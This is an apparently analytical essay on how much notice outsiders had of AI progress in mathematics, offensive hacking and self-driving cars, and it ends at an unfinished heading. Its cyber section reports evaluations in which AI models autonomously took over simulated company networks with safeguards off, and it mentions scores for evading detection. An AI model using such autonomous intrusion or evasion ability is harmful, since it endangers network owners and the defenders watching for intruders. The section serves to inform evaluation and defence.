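Google DeepMind's first Olympiad results came from specialised systems. AlphaGeometry, announced in January 2024, combined a language model with a program that uses fixed rules to derive everything it can from a diagram. When that wasn't enough to solve a problem, the language model suggested a point or line to add. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past Olympiad geometry problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier program and about 26 for an average gold medallist.

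In July 2024 AlphaGeometry 2 and a second system, AlphaProof, solved four of the six problems from that year's Olympiad. They scored 28 out of 42 points, which is silver-medal level and one point short of gold. People had to translate the problems by hand into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The systems took up to three days to solve some problems, while human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

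A year later, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Willison quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei's announcement that the model read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limits and without tools. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. The improvement was only one problem, but the score doesn't reflect that the specialised machinery, human translators and extra days were no longer needed.

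Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of original problems that can take specialists hours or days to solve. In November 2024 no model solved more than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3, its next reasoning model, had solved about a quarter. By the end of 2025 the best score was about 41%.

OpenAI had paid for the benchmark used in the December announcement and had access to most of the problems, though Epoch AI held some back. The version of o3 that customers could use from April 2025 differed from the one announced, and scored only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it on an updated set of problems. An outsider who took the announced score as a product's score would have been wrong for several months.

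### The first open problems

Research problems, unlike contest problems, may not have a known solution. By the end of 2023, AI systems were finding new mathematics in narrow areas where a program can score each attempt. One such result, which TensorFeed dates to December 2023, came from Google DeepMind's FunSearch, in which a language model wrote and rewrote short programs that searched for large sets of points with no three in a line. In May 2025, the company's AlphaEvolve extended the approach to dozens of problems. Both systems improved constructions and bounds, but neither wrote the long arguments typical of mathematics journals.

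In October 2025 OpenAI wrongly claimed that its model had solved ten open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within days Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, pointed out that the model had only found solutions already in print, as Mentat's *The redemption proof* recounts. The executive who had made the claim deleted it.

About three months later, in January 2026, ChatGPT solved an open problem, according to Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems*, which reposts a TechCrunch article. The software engineer Neel Somani pasted in the problem, let the model think for 15 minutes and came back to a full solution. He formalised the proof with another AI tool, and it checked out. This was perhaps the most useful of these signs for outsiders, because anyone could pay to use the same model.

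In February, eleven mathematicians set a cleaner test called First Proof, which gave AI a week to solve ten unpublished problems from their own research. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten, according to its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). The company later withdrew its claim to a sixth solution, but the model probably solved at least five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*. In the organisers' first trials, the best public systems had struggled with many of the questions.

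On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a well-known conjecture. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only very slightly faster than *n*, and the model showed that some arrangements have more pairs than that. Bloom, who had exposed the October claim, and eight other mathematicians co-authored a paper verifying the result.

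Mathematicians could see this coming before the autumn. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that Terence Tao and Akshay Venkatesh, both Fields medalists, agreed that AI would change their subject significantly. By the time the results of a second round of First Proof came out, The Washington Post counted more than 2,300 signatories to the Leiden Declaration, a manifesto on the use of AI in mathematics.

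### August and September 2026

On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results that an early version of GPT-6 Astra had produced on long-standing problems. Finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for), or roughly $200 each. The model then turned each argument into Lean code. Zvi Mowshowitz noted at the time, in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, that outsiders did not know how big a jump this was over the best public models. OpenAI released Astra about five weeks later, and outsiders could then start to find out.

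By then OpenAI already had something better, and on 8 September it published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a $1 million prize each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that such a flow can break down in a finite time.

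The proof came from an internal model that OpenAI called "significantly more capable" than Astra, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026). About 10,000 copies worked at once, at a cost of millions of dollars. According to the company's timetable, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI started the work when it heard rumours on 1 September, and the agents had their solution about 88 hours after launch.

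The rumours concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University. They had worked on the problem for almost a year, relying heavily on Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on their Codex sessions, and says he got no answer. If Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, was not using an unreleased Claude, the pair's work shows that a famous problem was within reach of two experts using mainly commercial tools. Outsiders who judged the state of the art by what a model could do alone would have missed this.

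### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. That announcement links the "internal frontier model" behind the manuscripts with the Navier–Stokes proof, so the same model apparently produced both.

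*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviews the release. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model produced a result worth publishing for about 9% of them and a full solution for about 6%. Ninety of the problems were on an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important in mathematics.

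The next day, in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026), the critic Gary Marcus complained that outsiders knew nothing about the procedure, the architecture or the failure rate. He was right about the procedure and the architecture, and OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the proofs. But anyone could estimate the failure rate from the number of problems attempted. Marcus also suggested that the system might only be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that would not generalize beyond mathematics. Training on checked answers does work best where answers are easy to check, so a jump in mathematics is weaker evidence about fields like legal advice than about programming.

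A few of the papers were wrong. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. None of the three had Lean code. About 45% of the manuscripts did, but the code did not always cover the main result. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

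Part of the jump from ten problems in August to 372 in October probably came from more effort. Leech and colleagues put the cost of an October result very roughly at $100 to $1,000, a range that includes August's $200. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million. OpenAI did not say how many problems it had tried in August, so outsiders can't tell how much of the jump came from a better model and how much from trying more problems.

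The best October results were also harder than anything in August, so effort alone does not explain the difference. One of them concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the zeros of the zeta function, the complex numbers at which it equals zero. All the interesting zeros have a real part between 0 and 1, and Riemann conjectured that it is always exactly ½. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from thin regions at the edges of that range, and those regions narrow toward zero width as the imaginary part grows. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which by symmetry also rules out interesting zeros with a real part below 1/8.

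The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The new result implies that the usual estimate of how many primes lie below *x* is off by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). The full hypothesis would lower this bound to roughly *x*^(1/2). For *x* = 10²⁴, the two bounds are roughly 10²¹ and 10¹². OpenAI said this proof did not come from its standard procedure, so it presumably took much more than three hours of computing.

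### The Riemann hypothesis

Forty-five days later Alpöge released his proof of the full hypothesis, 17 million lines of Lean code with no accompanying paper in English. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library, certified it the next day. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the library's own statement of the hypothesis, and several separate programs had checked the proof.

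It's hard to know what a reader should have made of the partial result of October, even though it looks like an obvious precursor. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined proving such a thing without also proving the whole hypothesis. A reader could have taken that as a sign that the rest was close, or that the experts' sense of what was close was no longer reliable. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, as Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

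The form of the proof had a clearer precursor. In September Anthropic had published a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Buzzard had to borrow a 96-core machine to compile. Mathematicians already knew that proof, so it showed only that a model could keep an argument of that length consistent.

The October and November results also measure different things. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, while most of OpenAI's results needed one prompt. The proof is therefore better evidence of what a leading mathematician and a model can do together than of what Claude could have done alone.

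### Did the intervals shrink?

| Step | Date | Months since the previous step | Could outsiders use the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva solves half of MATH | June 2022 | – | No |
| AlphaGeometry solves 25 of 30 geometry problems | January 2024 | 19 | Yes |
| Silver-level Olympiad score | July 2024 | 6 | No |
| o1, the first reasoning model | September 2024 | 1.6 | A weaker preview |
| o3 solves a quarter of FrontierMath | December 2024 | 3.3 | Four months later, in a weaker version |
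| Gold-level Olympiad score | July 2025 | 7 | No |
| ChatGPT user gets a solution to an open problem | January 2026 | 6 | Yes |
| At least five of ten First Proof problems | February 2026 | 1.3 | No |
| Unit distance conjecture disproved | May 2026 | 3 | No |
| Ten results from early Astra | August 2026 | 2.4 | Five weeks later |
| Navier–Stokes | September 2026 | 1.2 | No |
| 722 manuscripts | October 2026 | 0.9 | No |
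| Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | 1.5 | Unclear |

The first six intervals average about seven months, and the last six average under two. But adding more entries for recent years, which are easier to remember and better covered in the press, would shorten the intervals in any list like this. The Olympiad also takes place only once a year, so the gap between silver and gold had to be about twelve months or a multiple of that.

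A shorter list leaves less room for such choices. If we keep only six milestones: 50% on the MATH benchmark, Olympiad silver, Olympiad gold, the unit distance conjecture, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, the intervals between them are 25, 12, 10, 3.6 and 2.4 months. Each interval is shorter than the last, while the steps, if anything, got bigger. I would infer only a direction from these numbers, because someone who knew the outcome chose the list.

 

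FrontierMath measures progress on a fixed scale, but whether it shows a sudden jump depends on whether we count models that outsiders couldn't use. The best announced score rose by about 23 points in the six weeks to December 2024, then by only about 16 points in the following year. Among models that outsiders could use, most of the rise came during 2025. No single benchmark covers the full range from school contests to the Riemann hypothesis. For example, o1 solved about 95% of a sample of MATH, which left almost no room to measure later progress on that benchmark.

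### What outsiders could test

Outsiders could use the model immediately in only two of the thirteen steps, AlphaGeometry and the ChatGPT solution of January 2026, or in three if the weaker preview of o1 is counted. For the rest, they had to rely on announcements.

The July 2025 Olympiad gives the best measure of the gap between public and unreleased models. MathArena, a project that tests public models on new contest problems, ran them on the same six questions days before OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced scores of 35 out of 42. The best public model scored 13, below the 19 needed for bronze. Anyone relying on public models would have judged AI to be well short of a medal. In November 2025, DeepSeek released a downloadable model with a gold-level score on the same problems, so the public was about four months behind.

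A four-month delay mattered less in 2025 than it would have a year later. No other step in the table occurred from July to November 2025, whereas the last four all occurred within four months.

The nearest public precursor to the model that wrote the October manuscripts was GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale for about a month. OpenAI described Astra as the weaker of the two, but nobody has published its score on the same 4,000 problems, so the size of the gap is unknown. Outsiders did know that a stronger model existed, because OpenAI had said so on 8 September, four weeks before the release, and had called the model's performance a "step change".

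They also had the August figures, which put the cost at $200 a solution. At that rate, a company with a few million dollars to spend and a long list of open problems could plausibly expect hundreds of results, unless failures were far more common than successes. OpenAI had not published the failure rate in August, so they could have estimated anything from a few dozen results to thousands.

Even an announcement can come well after the result. Torres reports that Alpöge said the timing of his release was constrained, and that he had discussed the constraint with Anthropic's leadership. The public learned of the proof on 20 November, and Alpöge did not say how long Anthropic had known.

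## Finding and exploiting software flaws, 2016 to 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to take over a small simulated company network run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On 1 December AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest network in every run that finished.

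Hacking takes several skills, and AI did not acquire them all at once. An attacker must find a software flaw and write code to exploit it. To take over a network, the attacker must also complete many such steps in a row without getting stuck. Before 2026, outsiders had plenty of evidence that AI could find flaws and a fair amount that it could exploit them. They had only about two months' notice that a model might soon take over a whole network on its own.

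### Two simulated networks

The network that Mythos Preview beat, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps to take over. AISI thinks these would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI deliberately made the network easy by planting a route to the goal, leaving the network undefended, and not penalizing the models for setting off alarms.

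The harder network, Zero Energy, took AISI five months to design, build and secure. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research, and it has no planted attack route. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. AISI gave each model the goal of gaining control of the company's research systems and no other guidance.

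GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault cut off its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. That run was not typical. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

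Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, according to the abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other conditions. The machines ran automatic protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders, and one of the stronger Windows defences was off because it worked badly inside the simulation. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), they in effect started like an attacker who already had a foothold.

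Other differences may have made the test harder. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no real users, so it had fewer ways in. The models also had no internet access. More money or a human guide might have improved their results.

The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can work their way through a well-built network once inside. It is weaker evidence that they could break in, and almost no evidence of whether they could avoid a security team.

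An earlier test suggests that the last point matters. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a sharp rise in capability but no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on avoiding detection, compared with 51% for Sol. Yet it beat AISI's hardened network every time. Irregular's targets and AISI's surely differed in many ways, but one plausible reason for the different results is that Zero Energy had no defenders to evade.

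AISI cannot say how much harder the Zero Energy network is than The Last Ones, so nobody can express the step between them in years of earlier progress. The best measurement of a jump in this field is still Epoch AI's estimate that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, mostly at exploiting known flaws. By the same measure, GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from the same month, was two to three months ahead.

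### Contests, real flaws and leaderboards

In August 2016 DARPA, the American defence research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven machines found, exploited and repaired flaws in one another's software with no human help. The winner, Mayhem, earned its makers $2 million. It then came last against human teams in that year's DEF CON hacking contest.

Mayhem did not use a language model, and it ran on a stripped-down operating system that DARPA had written for the contest. Like the banks' cheque readers, it showed that a machine could do the job in a simplified setting, but gave little idea of when one could do it elsewhere. Five years later, in 2021, machines were still not taking over company networks.

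In DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, competing systems combined language models with older automatic methods to find flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs. The systems found 37% of the planted flaws in the semi-final of August 2024. In the final a year later, they found more than three-quarters, along with 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

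By then language models had also found flaws outside contests. In November 2024, 17 months before Mythos Preview, Google announced that its agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database program on almost every smartphone. The developers fixed the flaw the day it was reported, before it reached an official release. Google believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding such a flaw in widely used software.

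Many companies pay outsiders to report software flaws, and the platform HackerOne ranks the people who report them. In June 2025 an automated tester from the start-up XBOW reached the top of HackerOne's American leaderboard. XBOW's staff had checked and sent about 1,060 of its reports, of which companies had fixed roughly 130 and acknowledged about 300 more. The ranking rewards quantity as well as difficulty, so a program could lead it by sending many reports without being as skilled as the best people. The result was still good evidence that AI could find flaws that companies wanted to know about.

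The clearest numerical trend came from Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking contests. The best model solved 17.5% when Stanford researchers published the benchmark in August 2024, and 35% by the end of that year. By the end of 2025 the best score was 82%, which Epoch AI compares with a median forecast of 62%. Mythos Preview then came close to the maximum, which left Cybench of little use for measuring later models.

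Scores on AISI's own tasks rose just as steeply. No model could complete any of its expert-level tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them. But each task tests an isolated skill, so a model that solves three-quarters of them might still fail at a 32-step attack, in which one mistake can block every later step.

### Customers before the headlines

Security companies were selling AI-based software testing before 2026, and some open-source maintainers were using it. The best example is curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In September 2025 a researcher sent its maintainers a long list of possible problems that AI tools had found, which led to about 50 fixes.

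curl's maintainers had already used several AI scanners when they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it was much better than the earlier tools. The start-up AISLE claimed that some small, freely downloadable models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in judging how serious a flaw was and in raising fewer false alarms, partly because it could write an exploit to check that a flaw was real.

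An outsider who had asked curl's maintainers in late 2025 could have learned a good deal, but the evidence would have been mixed. The project had been complaining since early 2024 about worthless AI-written reports, and in January 2026 it stopped paying for reports because it received so many of these. Whether the tools produced useful reports depended largely on who was using them. At the time, the bad reports were at least as well known as the 50 fixes, though the fixes now seem easy to pick out as the sign that mattered.

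Finding flaws came before attacking networks because a scanner can be useful even if it is often wrong. A false report only wastes a maintainer's time, whereas an attack fails if the model gets stuck halfway. Early customers' use of these tools therefore gave good warning of AI's skill at finding flaws, but almost none of its skill at attacking networks.

### How much notice the graded tests gave

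AISI has tested AI's hacking abilities since 2023, moving to harder tests as models improved. Its results on simulated networks in 2026 were:

| Reported | Model | Network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None (average 16 of 32 steps) |
| April | Mythos Preview, early version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 (average 22 steps) |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
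| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

(Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. The GPT-5.5 figure comes from gentic.news.)

Partial credit on The Last Ones gave an early sign of progress that a pass-or-fail score would have hidden. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, so a model earns credit for getting part of the way. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, and AISI published that model's partial results in a paper before reporting on Mythos Preview. The paper showed that the best model could get halfway. Two months later another model finished.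 This was short notice, and readers could not have known whether the remaining steps would take two months or two years.

Most of the apparent progress in the May results probably reflected a delay in testing. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, noted that the results came just a month after the model's launch. But Epoch AI identifies the newer version as the one that Anthropic had given its partners on 7 April, while some early tests had used a weaker internal version. With only ten attempts, the difference between three successes and six could also be luck.

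Zero Energy gave no such intermediate sign. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released about two months later, succeeded in every completed run. AISI concedes that Sol might have succeeded with more time or better instructions, so the true gap may be smaller than the gap in scores. Still, a series of tests gives warning only if current models can partly pass one of them. In April AISI had written that networks without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models. It was right, but a model that could beat the harder network was already on sale by the time that network was ready.

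AISI's trend estimates were more useful, though they kept changing. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to gentic.news. Over the seven months from April to November 2026, a length of 20 hours would have grown to about 37 hours at the older rate and about 56 at the newer one. A forecaster in the spring should therefore have expected models to beat a network two or three times as demanding as The Last Ones by the end of the year, but nobody knows whether Zero Energy is more demanding than that.

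The closest warning came in August 2026, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that the coming GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level for hacking. A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. This fairly describes what AISI later saw. In September OpenAI gave Astra the Critical rating, and SecurityWeek reported that the model had found two previously unknown flaws on its own during one test. OpenAI's August statement gave anyone who took it seriously at least three months' notice of the Zero Energy result.

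AISI's staff were still surprised, even though they had better information than almost any outsider and had repeatedly raised their forecasts during the year. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

### What people did with the warning

The April results prompted action. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to selected defenders, and AISI started work on harder networks. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). It's hard to say how much of this was due to AISI's tests, because Anthropic had announced its own findings first.

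Software makers then issued fixes at record rates, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in late September that observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November the NCSC said there had been "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). If so, defenders had about five months between Mythos Preview's announcement and the start of the rise, and the June alert was about right.

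The Decoder reports that AISI regards the delay before freely downloadable models catch up with the best closed models as time for defenders to prepare. AISI's tests in 2025 put that delay at 6 to 10 months. In a later comparison, downloadable models matched what the best closed models had done only about four months earlier. But AISI cautioned that this does not predict when downloadable models will match Mythos Preview.

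The attackers behind the autumn's rise did not need anything that strong. The NCSC said they used cheap open models or illegally resold access, and that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. In April AISI had advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs, and in November those that had not taken these basic steps were still the most at risk.

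## Self-driving cars: early demonstrations and a long wait

In 1995 a computer steered a minivan for 98% of a drive across the United States. The public could first hail a car with nobody at the wheel 25 years later, and only in part of the Phoenix area in Arizona. The case is useful for measuring false alarms, meaning early demonstrations that are not soon followed by a widely available product.

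### Eight demonstrations

Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, fitted a Mercedes van with cameras and computers in the 1980s. His later cars could follow other vehicles in traffic and change lanes. On a trip from Munich to Denmark in 1995, one of them drove up to 158 km without help, but a person had to step in every 9 km on average. That summer, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego with their computer steering while they worked the pedals.

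DARPA held three races for driverless vehicles. In March 2004, the best entry covered just over 7 miles of a 142-mile desert course. Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a similar course. Google later hired leading members of the winning teams.

| Made public | Demonstration | What made it easier than real use | Years until October 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Dickmanns's van reaches 96 km/h on a motorway | Road closed to traffic | 33 |
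| 1994 | Dickmanns's cars drive 1,000 km on motorways around Paris | Safety driver | 26 |
| 1995 | Carnegie Mellon's minivan crosses the United States | People worked the pedals | 25 |
| 1995 | Dickmanns's car drives from Munich to Denmark and back | Safety driver | 25 |
| 2005 | Five vehicles finish DARPA's 132-mile desert race | No ordinary traffic | 15 |
| 2007 | Six vehicles finish DARPA's race through a mock town | No pedestrians | 13 |
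| 2010 | Google's cars have driven 140,000 miles on public roads | Safety driver | 10 |
| 2016 | Google reveals that a blind man rode alone in Austin in 2015 | A single short trip on a known route | 4 |

The last column gives the time from each demonstration to 8 October 2020, when Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix. If someone had predicted after each demonstration that such a service would open within ten years, six of the eight predictions would have been wrong, and the one made in October 2010 would have been right by a single day. With a five-year limit, seven would have been wrong. Predictions that driverless cars would be common within ten years would have failed in all seven cases where the ten years have passed. The eighth period ends in December 2026.

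These rates are rough because all eight demonstrations involve one technology, and some of the same people worked on several of them. That makes them closer to one long false alarm than to eight separate ones.

### What companies and officials predicted

| Date | Who | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people can use self-driving cars within five years | In 2017 Waymo gave selected Phoenix residents rides, with a safety driver |
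| August 2013 | Nissan | Several commercially viable self-driving models by 2020 | None |
| September 2015 | Anthony Foxx, US transportation secretary | Driverless cars in use all over the world within ten years | Services in some cities, mostly American and Chinese |
| August 2016 | Ford | Driverless cars in large numbers for ride-hailing by 2021 | Ford stopped funding its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022 |
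| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides in driverless cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
| November 2017 | Philip Hammond, UK finance minister | Driverless cars on British roads by 2021 | No commercial service by then |
| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in 2025, with an employee in each car |

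This list makes forecasters look worse than they were, because people like to collect failed predictions and companies had investors and recruits to impress. *The New York Times* did much better in October 2010, when it reported that even the most optimistic predictions put deployment more than eight years away. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said in 2016 that estimates of three years and thirty years were both partly right, because the cars would arrive in some places long before others. He described what followed well, though his statement would be hard to score as a forecast.

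### Fifteen cities

Growth after 2020 was slow, then fast. Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024. The forecasting company FutureSearch puts the figure at 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in late March 2026, a tenfold increase in under two years. Anyone who dismissed the field as a false alarm in 2022 would have been wrong fairly soon.

Since March, Waymo has said only that it gives "over half a million" rides a week. Official data from California suggest modest growth. Rides there reached about 357,000 a week in September, only 8% above April's peak (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

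Waymo operated in 15 American cities in late October, compared with six metropolitan areas in February (Hong 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It had about 4,000 cars and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter.

Waymo's deployment is still niche. According to FutureSearch, the fleet drives 6 million miles a week, or about 300 million a year. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for roughly one mile in 10,000.

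Waymo's timetables still slip, though by less than the old ones did. It planned to start commercial service in London in September 2026 but had no permit by the middle of that month, according to Popa (2026) in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*. It had also aimed for a million paid rides a week by the end of the year, which FutureSearch considers very unlikely.

Dickmanns and the Carnegie Mellon team had their successes on freeways in the 1990s, but the freeway has turned out to be one of the hardest places to run a robotaxi service. Waymo opened freeway rides to customers only in November 2025. It stopped the rides the following spring and recalled nearly 4,000 cars after 13 incidents in construction zones (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). Freeway rides resumed at the end of July. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles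 barred the cars from freeways again, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city that had them.

### Why the demonstrations said little about timing

A demonstration takes place mostly on ordinary roads, and long stretches of motorway are easy to drive. If a certain kind of dangerous situation arises once in a million miles, the 1995 trip across America, at about 2,850 miles, had a 0.3% chance of meeting it. Waymo's fleet would now meet it about six times a week.

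Self-driving cars also face many kinds of rare situation. Urmson used to show a film of a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck around the road with a broom. Waymo's recalls have involved flooded roads, stopped school buses, towed vehicles, chains, gates and utility poles, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* Engineers can fix each problem once they know about it, but each new city may bring others.

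A car that completes 99% of its trips safely sounds nearly finished. To see how far it is from acceptable, take the average Waymo ride in California, which Hubbard gives as 4.25 miles, and assume that every failure is a crash:

- Distance between failures at 99% success: 100 trips × 4.25 miles = 425 miles
- Distance between crashes for American drivers: 3.2 trillion miles a year ÷ 6 million crashes recorded by police ≈ 530,000 miles
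- Improvement needed: 530,000 ÷ 425 ≈ 1,250 times

To match the average driver, a self-driving car would need to complete about 99.999% of its trips successfully. If engineers halved the failure rate every year, getting there from 99% would take about ten years. If they halved it every two years, it would take about twenty. Passengers would notice little of this progress, because 99% of their trips already went well at the start.

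The assumption that every failure is a crash matters enormously. In California, Waymo's cars stop to get help from remote staff 4.9 times per thousand miles, which works out at about two stops per hundred average rides. By that measure, the service still falls short of 99%. It works because a car that is unsure can usually stop and ask, whereas the cars of 1995 needed a person ready to grab the wheel. Collisions are much rarer, at 6 per million miles, or one in about 39,000 rides of average length, and that figure includes the slightest contact. (It isn't comparable with the police figure, which leaves out most minor bumps.)

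Even if a self-driving car is safe enough, proving it takes a long time. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills people no more often than human drivers do. Google's cars had driven 140,000 miles when the company announced them. The Miami Herald later put Waymo's total at 170 million miles and reported the company's claim that its cars have a thirteenth as many injury-causing collisions as human drivers on the same routes.

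One bad accident can also end a programme. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, then Waymo's main American rival, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi service the next year.

Regulation seems to explain less of the wait than companies sometimes suggest. Arizona welcomed driverless cars from 2015 with few conditions, yet the public there still waited five years for a ride. Now that a working service exists, regulation matters more, for example in London and on California's freeways.

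### Radiologists and Watson

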